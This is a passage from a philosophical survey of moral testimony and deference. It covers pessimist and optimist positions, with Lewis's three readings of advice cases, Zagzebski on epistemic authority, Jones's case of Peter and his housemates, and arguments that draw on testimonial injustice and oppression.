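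Fritz reports that Hills, in her 2010 book, calls testimony a "rival basis" for moral belief. She thinks it is at best worthless, because you need to base the belief on the reasons anyway, and at worst makes you less likely to do so. The dazzled man is an example of the worst outcome, but most people can hear a friend agree with them without forgetting why they held the view. *testimony and moral understanding* (2013), a post on the blog *Philosophy, et cetera*, grants that testimony provides knowledge at best, and that understanding matters in ways that knowledge alone does not. It replies that this may make relying on testimony less than ideal, but doesn't show that we would understand more by disregarding a reliable speaker. "Worthless" also seems too harsh, because if you grasp some reasons for thinking an act wrong but know that your judgment is right only 60% of the time, you have good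 reason to welcome a second opinion.

In *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* (2020), Kenneth Boyd distinguishes deferential from cooperative testimony and argues that a hearer can gain moral understanding from the cooperative kind. He concludes that the problem with moral testimony applies only to deferential testimony. This is compatible with both Sliwa's claim that advice is testimony and Hills's claim that the problem lies in deferring. It doesn't rescue the advice argument, however, because a couple whose friend has helped them see the reasons for themselves are no longer deferring.

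Cooperation may still involve some deference, though. Jones and Schroeter argue that taking part well in joint deliberation can require limited moral deference, and that people who refuse it and trust themselves too much can derail the discussion. For example, a brother and sister might be deciding how to care for their father. If the sister says that their father's wish to stay at home deserves more weight than her brother is giving it, he may have to take her word for that for now so that they can get on with the rest of the decision.

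### Accepting advice without excuses

Sreenivasan is sympathetic to Sliwa's criticism of Hills's distinction, but his argument doesn't depend on that criticism. He stipulates in Country Cousin that the host accepts Gina's verdict about generosity only because she is reliable, so the host can't be said to be merely taking advice. Sreenivasan also denies that a reliable judge of generosity must be equally good at explaining her judgments. If Gina were a poor explainer, a host who followed Hills's instructions could learn very little from her, even though she would be right just as often.

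Sreenivasan describes his view as a plea for moral deference "without excuses". He thinks that even defenders of deference tend to assume there is something wrong with it that they have to explain or outweigh. He agrees that the host misses out on something valuable, such as an understanding of why generosity doesn't require the hotel. But suppose that the host can't understand this, however hard he tries. He won't gain any understanding whether he defers to Gina, guesses, or does nothing. So the value of understanding gives him no reason against deferring that Gina's reliability would have to outweigh.

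This challenges the pro tanto pessimist more seriously than any of Sliwa's stories, since it is meant to be a case in which nothing counts against deferring. Sreenivasan extends it to any other good that a deferrer supposedly lacks, provided that the deferrer couldn't attain that good either. A pessimist would have to find something that the host loses by deferring but would keep by guessing or doing nothing.

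Sreenivasan then considers a host who could work out the answer, and grants for the sake of argument that this would be his best option. Even then, he says, the host's mistake is deciding not to work it out, and he would make the same mistake if he guessed, so it isn't specific to deference. This is less convincing, because Sreenivasan has granted the objection of a pessimist who objects to deferring instead of thinking. It hardly helps the deferrer that guessing is open to the same objection. Eleanor seems to be in this host's position, because she asks her friend rather than thinking further, and Hills doesn't suggest that thinking would have been useless.

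The case also shows that deference and independent judgment can combine in a single decision. Gina tells the host only what generosity requires. He can judge for himself whether anything else matters, such as what he owes his own family. Sreenivasan sees no problem in this, since few people are reliable about all of morality and the host's conclusion will still be more reliable with Gina's help than without it.

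### Borrowing someone else's reasoning

In *Moral testimony: another defense*, Zhuang (2024) argues that people who trust moral testimony often still depend on their own judgment. According to his Principle of the Same Judgment, if a mature person can reasonably expect that she would reach the same or a similar judgment as the speaker, then, other things being equal, it is rational and right for her to accept what the speaker says without further thought.

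In Zhuang's example, Barney wonders whether it is wrong to download films for free. He asks Lily, who has thought hard about the question and whose moral views he shares. She says it is wrong, so he stops. Zhuang thinks Lily has drawn a conclusion that Barney's own beliefs already supported, and that the two of them have divided the labour of moral thinking, as researchers divide the labour of science. He doubts that anyone has worked through every ordinary moral rule, including the rules against lying, cheating and stealing. He also responds to the worry that this encourages laziness by arguing that a person who never thought about morality would have no outlook for a speaker to share, and so could not use the principle.

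The principle may explain why it feels more natural to rely on a like-minded friend than on an app. But Barney has only predicted how he would judge downloading films. He hasn't judged it himself, and if someone asked for his reasons, he would have to send them to Lily. The principle is also hard to apply to the people who most need advice. Tom and Sara want a friend who will not simply repeat the judgment they are inclined to make. They could say they would agree with her if they were unbiased, but this means little more than that she is reliable. Zhuang also allows that Barney might have two friends who satisfy the principle but disagree with each other, and that he may then accept the word of either. It is hard to see how he could reasonably expect to agree with both.

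### Can a pessimist count other people's views as evidence?

If moral judgments should not respond to bare verdicts, it seems that you should keep your moral views when other people disagree with them. Hills draws this conclusion, but Fritz argues that pessimists don't have to. He distinguishes three responses to disagreement. The numbers below continue the earlier illustration and show how each response could arise when you are 60% reliable, you say "permissible" and your friend says "wrong".

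| Friend's reliability | Result of weighing both verdicts | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | About 55% for "permissible" | Keep your belief with less confidence |
| 60% | 50% for each | Suspend judgment |
| 90% | About 86% for "wrong" | Switch to your friend's belief |

According to Fritz, only switching to someone else's moral view counts as deference, because only switching bases one of your moral beliefs on theirs. A pessimist can therefore object to switching while allowing you to lose confidence or suspend judgment.

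Hills rules out more than this because she regards disagreement as "non-explanatory evidence". A wise person's belief that an act is wrong may be a sign that it is wrong, but it isn't part of what makes it wrong. Fritz responds by imagining two people, Ephraim and Wanda, who both form their moral beliefs by thinking carefully about the reasons. Wanda also follows a rule he calls Minimal Humility. If she learns that the vast majority of people who have spent longer than she has on a question disagree with her, she becomes slightly less confident, so long as this doesn't mean giving up her belief. She can still explain her view, apply it to new cases and act on the reasons for it, just as Ephraim can. So paying attention to other people's opinions has not reduced her moral understanding.

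Suspending judgment has a drawback, since nobody can understand why a claim is true without believing it. But people suspend judgment to give themselves time to think, and Hills can hardly object to that. Fritz adds that anyone who wants moral understanding should also want to avoid thinking they understand why a claim is true when it is false, and disagreement can be a useful warning that they may have made this mistake.

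Lee, Robson and Sinclair, in *Moral Testimony as Higher-Order Evidence*, reach a similar position by treating testimony as evidence about your own reasoning. If you work out your share of a restaurant bill as £17.88 and the nine other diners all make it £17.99, you should suspect you have made a mistake. Similarly, a friend's disagreement on a moral question can be evidence that your thinking has gone wrong, even if it could never be a proper basis for a new moral belief. They think even someone who prizes moral independence can accept this, since checking your own judgment is part of thinking for yourself.

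Lee and colleagues tentatively suggest one limit that is specific to morality. Sally and Bertie are equally reliable moral judges, and both say that eating meat is wrong. Sally never eats it, while Bertie lives on steak and invests in factory farming. It seems to Lee and colleagues that Bertie's opinion should count for less, perhaps for nothing, though they report that one referee did not share this intuition. The arithmetic above gives equally reliable people equal weight, so if the intuition is sound, it must depend on something other than how likely Bertie is to be right. One possibility they consider is that moral inquiry aims to get people to act rightly together, not only to agree.

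Fritz ends by objecting that his own view looks arbitrary, because it lets other people's opinions move you as far as suspending judgment but no further. Nothing special happens in the arithmetic as the friend's reliability rises above 60%. He answers by distinguishing confidence in a claim from outright belief in it. Perhaps your confidence should follow the evidence, including what other people think, while the standards for outright moral belief are much stricter. You could then be 86% confident that the act is wrong and still not be entitled to believe that it is.

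That position is consistent, but it leaves a pessimist with less to object to than it first appears to. Someone who is 86% confident that an act is wrong will usually not do it. If she refrains because her friend says the act is wrong, she is acting on a moral claim because of someone else's word, which is deference whether or not she believes the claim outright.

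## Lewis's objection: three readings of the advice cases

Lewis would reply that pessimists don't object to what this woman does, since she hasn't formed an outright belief. This reply is part of his larger objection to the advice argument. Wedding and Trip leave open what people do with their friend's answer, and Lewis considers three ways of completing the stories. The agents may weigh the answer as evidence, in which case they aren't deferring. They may defer under pressures that excuse it. Or they may defer fully about how the moral reasons balance, and he thinks their behaviour is then as troubling as Eleanor's. He calls this a trilemma because an optimist has to choose one of these readings and none refutes pessimism.

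### What pessimists object to

Lewis thinks pessimists object to deference that is full, outright, indefinite and doxastic. Deference is full when the belief rests solely on what someone else said, outright when the person believes the claim instead of just becoming a little more confident in it, indefinite when it has no end date, and doxastic when it produces a belief. In support, he quotes McGrath, who found it odd to believe that capital punishment is wrong "simply on the basis of your testimony".

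The word "doxastic" matters because people can accept a claim without believing it. Accepting a claim means taking it as true for some purpose, such as deciding what to do. A walker who doesn't know whether the ice will hold may accept that it won't and go the long way round. Lewis points out that we can't directly control what we believe but can control what we accept, so a claim we have only accepted is usually easier to give up. In Trip, Anna could accept that she ought to tell her family the truth, tell them, and still regard the moral question as open.

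Howell draws a similar line between deferring in belief and deferring in action. If he has a shaky sense of style, he may wear whichever shirt his wife recommends without forming a view on whether it looks best. But he finds it plausible that deferring in action is harmless with shirts and not with morality. Covaci (2019) likewise defends a pessimism that covers acting on moral testimony as well as forming beliefs. There is good reason to include action. Lewis's version of pessimism doesn't cover a man who does whatever Google Morals recommends, every day, while believing none of it, yet his behaviour looks at least as strange as Eleanor's.

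### Weighing advice as evidence

Suppose Tom and Sara treat their friend's opinion as one piece of evidence and weigh it against everything else they know. Lewis says they then reach their own conclusion, so their deference is at most partial. His point is mainly about what their belief rests on, rather than how hard they think. Many pessimists want moral beliefs to rest on the features that make an act right or wrong, and the couple's belief still rests partly on those.

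Lewis allows that you can weigh advice alongside your other evidence about the act or, as Lee and colleagues do, treat it as evidence about how well you have reasoned.

Habgood-Coote (2024), in *Thinking Together*, gives some support to the idea that people can take advice without deferring. He rejects the picture of an ignorant person asking a wise one for a verdict. On his account, the adviser helps think through the problem as if it were a shared concern, but the person who asked still makes the decision. This explains how people can get advice from their equals, or even from someone who knows less. However, a person can make the decision and still defer on a moral question. For example, Anna's friend might tell her that dodging her family's questions would be lying. Anna might believe this solely because her friend says so, and then decide for herself whether to lie.

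The line between full and partial deference is also less useful to pessimists than it first appears. Wiland (2021), in *Guided by Voices*, defines accepting testimony differently. He says you accept someone's testimony if you believe it for a testimonial reason that makes the difference to whether you believe it. You also accept it if the testimony would have been enough by itself if you had no other reasons for or against. Suppose the considerations on each side seem evenly matched to Anna, and her friend's word settles the matter. Wiland would say that she has accepted moral testimony, while Lewis can say that she has only weighed evidence.

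Lewis can use the narrower definition, but the same description could fit a slightly altered Eleanor. She knows that animals suffer on farms, thinks her own enjoyment also counts for something, and can't tell which matters more, so she lets her friend's word tip the balance. She has weighed the testimony against other evidence, but few people who disliked the original story will find this one much better. Most adults have some thoughts of their own about most moral questions. If giving those thoughts a little weight is enough to avoid full deference, pessimists are objecting to something quite rare.

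Lewis also recommends weighing to people who are biased. He thinks it seems "irresponsible and unmotivated" for them to ignore all their own evidence when they could combine it with the friend's opinion. But to do that, they need some idea of how reliable their own judgment is. Tom and Sara can't tell how biased they are, and if they underestimate their bias, they will give their own opinion too much weight. They could ask the friend how much to trust themselves, but then they would be deferring to the friend about that.

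If their judgment is worth nothing, weighing gives the same result as deferring, as the earlier calculation showed. Lewis grants that people in such a bad position should defer. He says less about people who know they are biased but not how badly. They may do best to adopt a simple rule, such as letting a particular friend settle any question about family money. Such a rule ignores some evidence, but following it could still lead them to the truth more often than trying to correct for a bias they can't measure.

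### Deferring under pressure

Now suppose Tom and Sara do defer, because they have a decision to make. Lewis thinks that people who face practical questions often have defeaters for their reason not to defer. They may be short of time, biased, impaired or just uncertain what to do, or a great deal may depend on the answer. A pro tanto pessimist, whom Lewis (2020) elsewhere calls a moderate pessimist, can allow deference in these circumstances. So our comfort with Wedding may show only that other considerations outweigh the couple's reason not to defer. A true counterexample would be a case of moral deference that has no defeaters and still doesn't bother us. Lewis says that, to his knowledge, nobody has presented one.

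Knutzen gives urgency similar importance in *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*. If a question isn't urgent, a person can suspend judgment and think about it longer, so she doesn't need to start by deferring.

Lewis's list of defeaters is too broad to make the demand for a case without them fair. It includes being uncertain what to do, and nearly everyone who asks for moral advice is uncertain. Uncertainty can't be enough by itself, because then nearly every advice case would contain a defeater and optimists could hardly ever meet the demand. Eleanor's case would contain one too, since she asks her friend about a question she hasn't settled. Her deference should then seem excusable, and pessimists would lose their best example.

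With uncertainty removed from the list, pessimism is easier to test because it has a consequence that could turn out to be false. The couple in Wedding aren't described as being in a hurry. Suppose the wedding is a year away, the sum is small, and a rich aunt will cover any shortfall, so Tom and Sara gain nothing by asking his parents for more. If defeaters were keeping us comfortable with the original story, we should grow uneasy as they disappear. It isn't obvious that we do, though someone else might react differently.

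But time limits, high stakes and bias are also among the main reasons for taking advice, so without them a person may have little reason to defer. For example, a woman finishes a novel in which a man keeps a trivial promise to his dead uncle and so fails to help a neighbour. She wonders all evening whether he did wrong and can't decide. Her sister, a better judge of such things, says that he did, and the woman believes her. She has no deadline and nothing to gain. If her deference seems slightly odd, this may be only because she didn't need to settle the question.

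Sreenivasan's Country Cousin, which Lewis doesn't discuss, is a more promising candidate. The host seems neither biased nor impaired, and not much depends on where his cousin sleeps for a few nights. He does have to decide before the cousin arrives, and he can't see for himself what generosity requires. Lewis could call either a defeater. But the host is an ordinary adult who is less perceptive about generosity than Gina, which is different from being drunk or exhausted. A pessimist who excuses deference by everyone with similar limits gives up most of the view.

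Pessimists should also resist Lewis's assumption that where deference is permissible all things considered, it "should not be intuitively troubling". Outweighed reasons often still matter. If a family emergency stops you from helping a friend move house, for example, you still owe him a phone call. Knutzen relies on this feature of pro tanto reasons. He argues that if competent adults have a standing reason not to defer, it is reasonable for them to feel some unease even when they ought to defer. However, few people feel this unease about Tom and Sara.

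Perhaps the reason against deferring is too weak for anyone to notice when something else outweighs it, or perhaps the couple's circumstances cancel it. Howell takes a similar view of young children, whose deference he doesn't consider even pro tanto bad. But if the circumstances cancel the reason, nothing counts against Tom and Sara's deferring, and Lewis's principle has an exception among mature adults. Lewis could write that exception into the principle, as he already does for people who aren't morally mature, but he would then have to give up the claim that moral deference by mature adults is always pro tanto wrong.

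### Deferring about how reasons balance

Some people know which moral considerations matter and want help only with comparing them. Lewis adapts an example of this from Wiland's *Rossian Deontology and the Possibility of Moral Expertise* (2014). The title refers to W. D. Ross, who held that there are several basic duties and no general formula for ranking them when they conflict.

Eric and Sarah are educated and morally mature, and they agree about all the relevant non-moral facts. They disagree about whether capital punishment is wrong. Both think exactly two moral considerations bear on the question. The first is that executing murderers deters would-be murderers, which grounds a pro tanto duty to execute murderers. The second is that courts make mistakes, so some innocent people are executed, which grounds a pro tanto duty not to. Eric and Sarah disagree only about which duty is stronger.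 Eric believes Sarah is better at weighing the duties, so he defers to her.

According to Lewis, Wiland finds nothing intuitively troubling about deference of this kind. If Wiland is right, the case comes close to meeting Lewis's demand, because nobody is rushing Eric, he has no obvious bias, and he isn't about to execute or pardon anyone. Lewis replies that the case seems innocent only while its details are vague. He thinks it becomes just as troubling as the standard examples once we make clear that the deference is full, outright and lasting.

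In that version of Eric's story, which Lewis doesn't spell out, Sarah says that the danger to innocent people matters more. On her word alone, Eric ranks the duties as she does, concludes that capital punishment is wrong, and goes on believing it. Covaci reports that deferring to a reliable expert about capital punishment triggers negative intuitions, and McGrath has the same reaction. But Eric already accepts both duties and takes only their ranking from Sarah. On Howell's view, deference is less troubling when you know which values your adviser is applying and that they are your own. Eric knows what Sarah is weighing, but she gives the two duties different weights than he does, so she is not merely doing a calculation for him.

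It isn't clear that Eric's deference is full. His belief about the ranking rests solely on Sarah's word, but his belief that capital punishment is wrong also rests on his own view that the execution of innocent people is a serious moral reason against it. If this makes the deference partial, Lewis's pessimist has no objection to Eric's belief about capital punishment. If it doesn't, Lewis needs to explain why Tom and Sara's own reasons make their deference partial when they weigh a friend's advice.

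Wiland's 2021 book offers another defence of such deference. Wiland argues that if you know the relevant considerations and are unsure only whether the act is wrong, testimony can supply the answer and give you quite a bit of moral understanding. Eric can say more than Eleanor about why he holds his view. He can say that the deaths of innocent people whom courts condemn matter more than deterrence. But he can't say why they matter more, and if new evidence halved the number of wrongful executions, he might have to ask Sarah again. So Eric gains some understanding from her, though not enough to satisfy a pessimist who wants people to be able to apply their moral views to new cases.

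### Does Trip\* have to trouble us?

Lewis revises Trip into a case he calls Trip\*. The story begins as before, but now the friend tells Anna that she morally ought to tell her family about her plans. Solely because of this advice, Anna forms the outright belief that she ought to, and she will keep that belief unless she gets a reason to drop it. Lewis says her deference is just as troubling as Eleanor's. He gives no argument for this, so Trip\* will persuade only readers who share his reaction.

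Fileva, herself a pessimist, says that people are expected to at least try to reason through a moral issue before handing it to someone else. Anna has tried, while Eleanor asks her friend instead of thinking further, so a reader who holds Fileva's view has a reason to think worse of Eleanor than of Anna.

That Anna's belief lasts also matters less than it seems to. Most of us keep most of our beliefs until we get a reason to drop them. Anna's belief is about one trip, so she will rarely need it once she is home, whereas Eleanor has to apply hers every time she eats.

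Knutzen thinks that how people sustain their moral beliefs matters far more than how they first acquire them. He would find it disappointing if you told him that hunting arctic foxes to extinction is wrong and, twenty years later, he still believed it only because you said so. He sees no such problem with still taking your word about how far the foxes range. On this view, Trip\* may bother people because they imagine Anna never thinking about the question again. Their reaction would then be little evidence about the original Trip, where she can still think about it on the plane.

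Trip\* also keeps two features that Lewis elsewhere treats as excuses: Anna is about to leave, and she still can't decide. Lewis could answer that her situation excuses her for accepting her friend's verdict but not for believing it. He says that someone who can choose between the two and chooses to believe solely on testimony has done something off-putting. But he distinguished acceptance from belief partly because we can't directly control what we believe. If Anna hears an answer from someone she knows to be reliable, she may find herself convinced. She could remind herself that the question is still open, but failing to do this seems a small fault.

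Even if the two cases are equally troubling, neither may be very troubling. Brick (2024), in *Deference to Moral Testimony and (In)Authenticity*, asked 451 people in the United States how they felt about Eleanor, on a scale from 1 (very negatively) to 5 (very positively). The average was 3.60 when Eleanor thought the matter through herself and 2.86 when she deferred. Deferring clearly lowered people's opinion of her, but the average was still close to the neutral point of 3. Brick counts Lewis among the pessimists but did not test Trip\*. A survey that gave some people Trip and others Trip\* would show whether Lewis's additions have the effect he expects.

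Readers who do find Trip\* troubling might blame the quality of the advice. In her later paper, which does not mention Lewis, Sliwa says Eleanor's mistake is to settle for poor advice, since her friend only answers a yes-or-no question. Anna's friend does much the same in Trip\*. A pessimist may think Sliwa has conceded the point, because settling for a bare verdict is very close to what pessimists object to.

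Sliwa's examples of good advice don't fit neatly into any of Lewis's three readings. In one, Chiara is working on a project with a senior academic, who snaps at her in a meeting when she disagrees with him. She keeps going over what she might have done wrong, until a friend tells her that her colleague threw a tantrum. Chiara then sees his behaviour, rather than hers, as the embarrassing part of the meeting. Sliwa counts this as deference because Chiara trusts her friend to know how to make sense of what happened. Chiara could have rejected the advice on the grounds that her friend works from home and might not understand relationships between colleagues.

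Chiara has taken on trust a new way of looking at the meeting, rather than simply adopting a verdict or weighing her friend's remark as evidence for a single claim. Lewis could still reply that she can now see for herself that her colleague was out of line, so her belief no longer rests solely on her friend's word.

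## Cases where deferring seems better than judging alone

Sliwa argues that there is nothing wrong with taking advice. Other optimists go further, arguing that deferring well is part of good character, that people sometimes ought to defer, or that someone who defers can gain things she would miss by working out the same answer alone. If any of them is right, it may seem that pessimists must be wrong.

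Covaci (2019), in *Against Moral Deference*, thinks pessimists can accept nearly all of this, because these cases show at most that the benefits of deferring outweigh whatever is bad about it. So citing more benefits doesn't necessarily strengthen the objection to pro tanto pessimism. It may help an optimist more to point out what the person could have done instead.

### A virtue for people with limitations

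In *Virtue and Moral Deference*, Julia Driver (2015) argues that deferring is compatible with being virtuous, although Lewis counts her among the pessimists. She calls responsible moral deference a coping virtue, a trait that is valuable because it makes up for a person's own deficiencies or for circumstances that stop the person from using the moral understanding she has, such as a lack of time to deliberate.

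Suppose a hospital volunteer has a few minutes to decide whether to let a man see his dying father, who once said he never wanted to see his son again. She can't tell what would be right, so she asks an experienced nurse and does what the nurse says. As Covaci explains Driver's argument, a conscientious person in this position cares more about doing the right thing than about cultivating her own virtue. The volunteer puts the two men ahead of working out the answer herself, which seems to speak well of her.

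The word "responsible" limits the claim. A responsible deferrer presumably has some idea of when her own judgment is likely to fail and whose is likely to be better. The claim doesn't cover somebody who asks a friend out of laziness.

Driver grants that it would be better to have no limitations and so not to need other people's judgment. Covaci says this already leaves room for pessimism. It is certainly compatible with Howell's mild version, which holds that needing to defer shows that a person is less than ideal. But we can regret a limitation without objecting to its remedy. For example, it would be better not to need glasses, but there is nothing wrong with a short-sighted person wearing them.

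A pessimist might answer that glasses restore a person's sight, while the volunteer still doesn't understand why the nurse is right. In that case, a guide dog is a closer comparison. It helps its owner cross the road safely without enabling her to see the traffic, and there is nothing wrong with using one.

Covaci also suggests that pessimists could concede that nothing at all is wrong with deference when a person has no other way to reach the answer, and object only when she could have judged for herself. Driver's argument doesn't count against this narrower view, because a person with enough time and ability has no limitation that deference would make up for.

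### Zagzebski on moral exemplars

Linda Zagzebski argues that a rational person will take some beliefs on authority, including moral ones. She first set out the argument in a 2012 book and summarises it in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014). Everyone has to trust their own faculties, since nobody can check their perception, memory or reasoning without using them. Other people have faculties of the same kind, so it would be inconsistent to trust only your own. If you reflect carefully, you will conclude that some people are more likely than you to reach the truth.

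She gives two conditions, either of which justifies you in treating another person's belief as authoritative:

1. You conscientiously judge that you are more likely to form a true belief and avoid a false one if you believe what she believes than if you try to work out the answer yourself.
2. You conscientiously judge that believing what she believes is more likely to give you a belief that will survive your own conscientious reflection.

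Zagzebski says that if someone meets either condition, that person's belief should replace your other reasons on the question rather than add to them. She adapts this idea from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who argued that people who only sometimes follow a better-placed authority do worse than they would by always following it.

Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that you are right 60% of the time and your friend 90%. If you always believe her, you will be right 90% of the time. The two of you will disagree 42% of the time, and if you stick to your own view in half of those disagreements, chosen at random, you will be right only 75% of the time overall.

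Arnon Keren objects that you can also suspend judgment. If you did so whenever you and your friend disagreed, you would have a false belief only 4% of the time instead of 10%, but a true one only 54% of the time. Zagzebski replies that an authority can recommend suspending judgment too. She allows that someone who cares more about avoiding error than about believing the truth could reasonably suspend judgment more often.

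She applies the same conditions to morality. In *Moral exemplars in theory and practice* (2013), she argues that we identify exemplars, people of outstanding goodness, through admiration that we have reflected on, without first needing a theory of goodness. Her examples of the wisest people include Socrates, Jesus and the Buddha. Most of us have no such person to ask, but the conditions can also apply to someone like Gina in *A plea for moral deference*, because the host only needs to trust her generosity.

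Zagzebski nevertheless doubts that people learn most of their morality by taking someone's word. According to *A Review of Linda Zagzebski's Epistemic Authority* (Jensen, Joly Chock and colleagues, 2017), she thinks testimony provides neither motivation nor understanding. In her view, a person takes an emotion on authority, and the emotion then supports the moral belief. For example, you might admire a colleague, notice her indignation at how your office treats its cleaners, and come to share it because you trust her. You depend on her, but you now feel the indignation yourself, which is more than Eleanor seems to get from her friend.

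So the two conditions are a good answer to pessimists who think moral deference is irrational or a poor way to reach the truth, but not to those who think a deferrer lacks moral understanding, because Zagzebski agrees that nobody can get such understanding from an authority's testimony. Covaci's reply works well here, since someone can have a justified belief and still lack something valuable.

Baril, in *Epistemic Authority*, a review of the book, suggests that reaching moral beliefs through one's own understanding may be an important part of living well. If so, deferring can make a person more likely to reach the truth and still be something she can't accept on reflection. For example, a woman might be more likely to reach the truth about divorce by believing her priest, yet be unable to accept holding such a belief on his authority.

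Jensen and colleagues instead worry that prejudices can survive reflection because people don't notice them. A community might reflect as carefully as it can and still conclude that it should distrust a scientist who is a woman. Under Zagzebski's conditions, the community could then be justified in ignoring the person who knows best.

### Peter and his housemates

*Second-Hand Moral Knowledge* (Jones 1999) describes a man who opposes sexism but fails to trust women's judgment. Peter has lived for two years in a housing cooperative that admits new members only by unanimous decision. Several times, other members have rejected men they thought were sexist. Peter can recognise egregious sexism, and his housemates can sometimes get him to see a less obvious instance, but often he can't grasp why they are calling someone sexist. He thinks simply trusting them would be irresponsible. He comes to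 believe that the vetoes are making the cooperative's decisions unjust, and he moves out.

Jones thinks Peter should have been willing to believe the women. Sliwa makes a weaker claim about Tom and Sara, that they do nothing wrong by deferring but may not be obliged to. Like Jones, Enoch thinks people are sometimes obliged to defer, though his argument concerns the risk of wronging others.

The women have probably experienced more sexism than Peter has, and Sliwa cites Peter's case to support her point that moral discernment improves with practice. The women also have more reason to notice sexism, since they would have to live with the applicant. Wiland adds in his 2021 book that good and bad experiences teach people what matters and how much. So the women may know better than Peter whether an applicant's jokes are sexist and how bad it would be to hear them every morning.

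Peter can know that his housemates have this discernment without sharing it. Wiland says that you can identify people with moral knowledge you lack if you have a "theory of error", some grasp of why they might be better placed to know than you are. Peter knows he misses subtle cases of sexism, and he can easily see why women would miss fewer. He also has something like a track record to go on, because whenever his housemates have managed to show him that a man was sexist, he has learned that they had noticed something real before he did.

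In a review of Jones's article, Wiland (1999) doubts that Peter would be deferring about morality. Perhaps Peter would learn only that an applicant treats men and women differently, which is a non-moral fact. He could then apply his own principle that such treatment is unjust unless there is some special reason for it. Jones had anticipated part of this objection by pointing out that "sexist" also implies that the different treatment is morally unjustified. Wiland thinks Peter could use his principle to make that judgment himself.

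Jones replied that the principle is no help in a society where almost all the norms for how people interact depend on gender. This seems right. Suppose an applicant offers to carry the women's boxes upstairs but not the men's. Peter can see this and still not know whether it is sexist, old-fashioned or just kind. If he treated every such difference as unjust until someone explained it, he would have to object to nearly everybody. He needs the women's judgment about which differences are objectionable.

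In practice, Peter's housemates would probably also tell him some facts, such as whom the applicant interrupted. For a pure case of moral deference, we can imagine that Peter has watched a recording of the interview and that his housemates have pointed out every interruption. He knows everything they know about what happened but still can't see that it was sexist.

Wiland also objected that believing the women wouldn't have committed Peter to doing anything. Peter could have accepted that the men were sexist and moved out anyway, because he preferred to live somewhere with majority voting. So Wiland thought philosophers should concentrate on moral advice, which tells a person what to do. Jones answered that Peter left because he wanted no part in unjust decisions. If he had believed the women, he would not have thought the decisions unjust, and he would have stayed.

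Jones agreed that "these men are sexist" is not advice, but she considered testimony the more basic idea. To advise someone well, you usually have to know a lot about her life and values, so people mostly advise those close to them. People can also give testimony to those they are not close to. If Jones is right, Peter's case extends the optimist's argument beyond friends who help each other with decisions.

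Covaci replies that someone can have a duty to defer, all things considered, and still have a pro tanto reason not to. Peter's reason was that he wanted to be able to endorse the decisions he took part in. If he deferred and a rejected applicant asked him why, he would have to send the man to someone else. That is a loss, but he wouldn't avoid it by refusing to believe the women. He still couldn't explain what was wrong with the applicant, and he would also have got the moral question wrong. Jones suggests that deferring would even have brought him closer to what he wanted, because he could then have identified with the group's decision.

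So the case comes close to showing that deference can be faultless, if Peter can't learn to see what the women see. A pessimist could use Covaci's retreat and exempt Peter because he has no better option. But this exemption would be large, since many men will be in Peter's position on some question about sexism, and most people will be in it on some question about a life unlike their own.

### Wronging the speaker

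Jones's complaint is mainly that Peter ends up with the wrong belief. In *Moral Testimony: Going on the Offensive* (2017), Wiland uses the idea of testimonial injustice to argue that a person who refuses moral testimony can also wrong the speaker. Fricker (2007) says a speaker suffers this injustice when a hearer's prejudice leads him to give her less credibility than she deserves.

In Covaci's account of Wiland's argument, a hearer who disbelieves someone in this way misses what the speaker knows and also harms the speaker. The speaker may lose opportunities and confidence, and may fail to develop their intellectual abilities. The hearer also denies them their proper place among people whose word counts. Believing them can help repair the damage.

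Wiland also draws on what Fricker calls hermeneutical injustice, in which prejudice has left a society without the concepts that some people need to make sense of their experience. Before anyone had the concept of sexual harassment, many women struggled to explain what was happening to them, even to themselves. This poses a difficulty for Hills's advice to ask a speaker for reasons and accept her moral claim only if the reasons are good. A woman might have known that her boss was wronging her without being able to explain it in a way that he, or a sympathetic friend, could follow. A friend who took Hills's advice might then have gone years without believing her.

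Wiland also argues that accepting moral testimony creates epistemic solidarity. In his view, people live better together when they rely on each other's views about how to live, and become alienated from one another if they never do. He therefore reverses the asymmetry thesis, holding that deferring is sometimes better on moral questions than on non-moral ones.

The argument from injustice doesn't apply, however, to a man who never accepts anyone's bare word on a moral question, whether the speaker is a bishop, his brother or the woman next door. He may be stubborn, but he doesn't give the woman less credibility because of prejudice, so he doesn't commit testimonial injustice in Fricker's sense. He could even think that she is probably right and that he has a duty to find out whether she is.

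Wiland could reply that an even-handed policy can still have uneven effects. The man probably absorbed many of the bishop's views as a child and no longer thinks of them as testimony. His neighbour is telling him something he hasn't heard before, so his strictness will mostly affect her. This gives him good reason to worry about his policy, but it doesn't show that he wrongs her each time he wants to think before he agrees.

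Pearlman and Williams argue that people have a prima facie duty, one that other considerations can override, to defer to members of marginalised groups who testify about their own marginalised experience. They distinguish believing the testimony because you trust the speaker from acting appropriately in response to it, which you may have to do even if you don't believe her. A manager who isn't convinced that a nickname is racist can still tell his staff to stop using it. This distinction helps with the problem that people can't simply decide to believe something.

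Chamberlain (2024), in *Moral testimony and epistemic privilege*, applies a similar requirement to philosophers, who might expect to be exempt because their work demands a critical stance. Chamberlain argues that philosophers who are not marginalised can properly address certain moral claims about marginalised people's experiences only through continuing discussion with those people, which must begin from trust. This approach leaves more room for later criticism than deferring once and for all would.

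Wiland expected pessimists to say that, even in his cases, it would be better still to form the same belief without relying on anyone. He replies by appealing to solidarity, since someone who works everything out alone misses the good of relying on others. Covaci answers that pessimists don't need to make that comparison. They can accept that deferring to the neighbour is better than judging alone, and claim only that something about that deference is bad.

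Her answer is consistent, but it makes a large concession. Many pessimists treat thinking for yourself as the ideal and deferring as falling short of it. If Covaci's pessimist is right, thinking for yourself may be the worse option even for someone who does it perfectly well.

### When the powerful seem more reliable

Dular (2017), in *Moral Testimony under Oppression*, also starts from injustice but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. She argues that people have a moral obligation not to defer when they are uncertain about a moral question and think someone else is more reliable, conditions that Sliwa and Zagzebski regard as excellent grounds for deferring.

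Her reason is that both conditions tend to follow social status. An oppressive society teaches some people to doubt themselves and teaches everyone whose judgment to respect. Suppose a young nurse thinks a senior doctor was wrong to joke about a patient. He tells her it was harmless, and she begins to wonder whether she is too sensitive. She is uncertain, and he seems wise and experienced. If she defers, she may get the answer wrong, and she helps preserve the hierarchy that made her doubt herself. Dular thinks perpetuating such hierarchies is the most serious harm that deferring would do.

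Her argument is a serious problem for Zagzebski's first condition. The nurse may judge, as conscientiously as she can, that she is more likely to be right if she believes the doctor, but her society has distorted the judgment she uses to decide whom to trust. The argument applies much less to Peter. His society encourages him to trust himself over the women, so he would be working against the hierarchy by believing them. It would be strange if Peter had a duty to keep doubting his housemates because deference harms the nurse.

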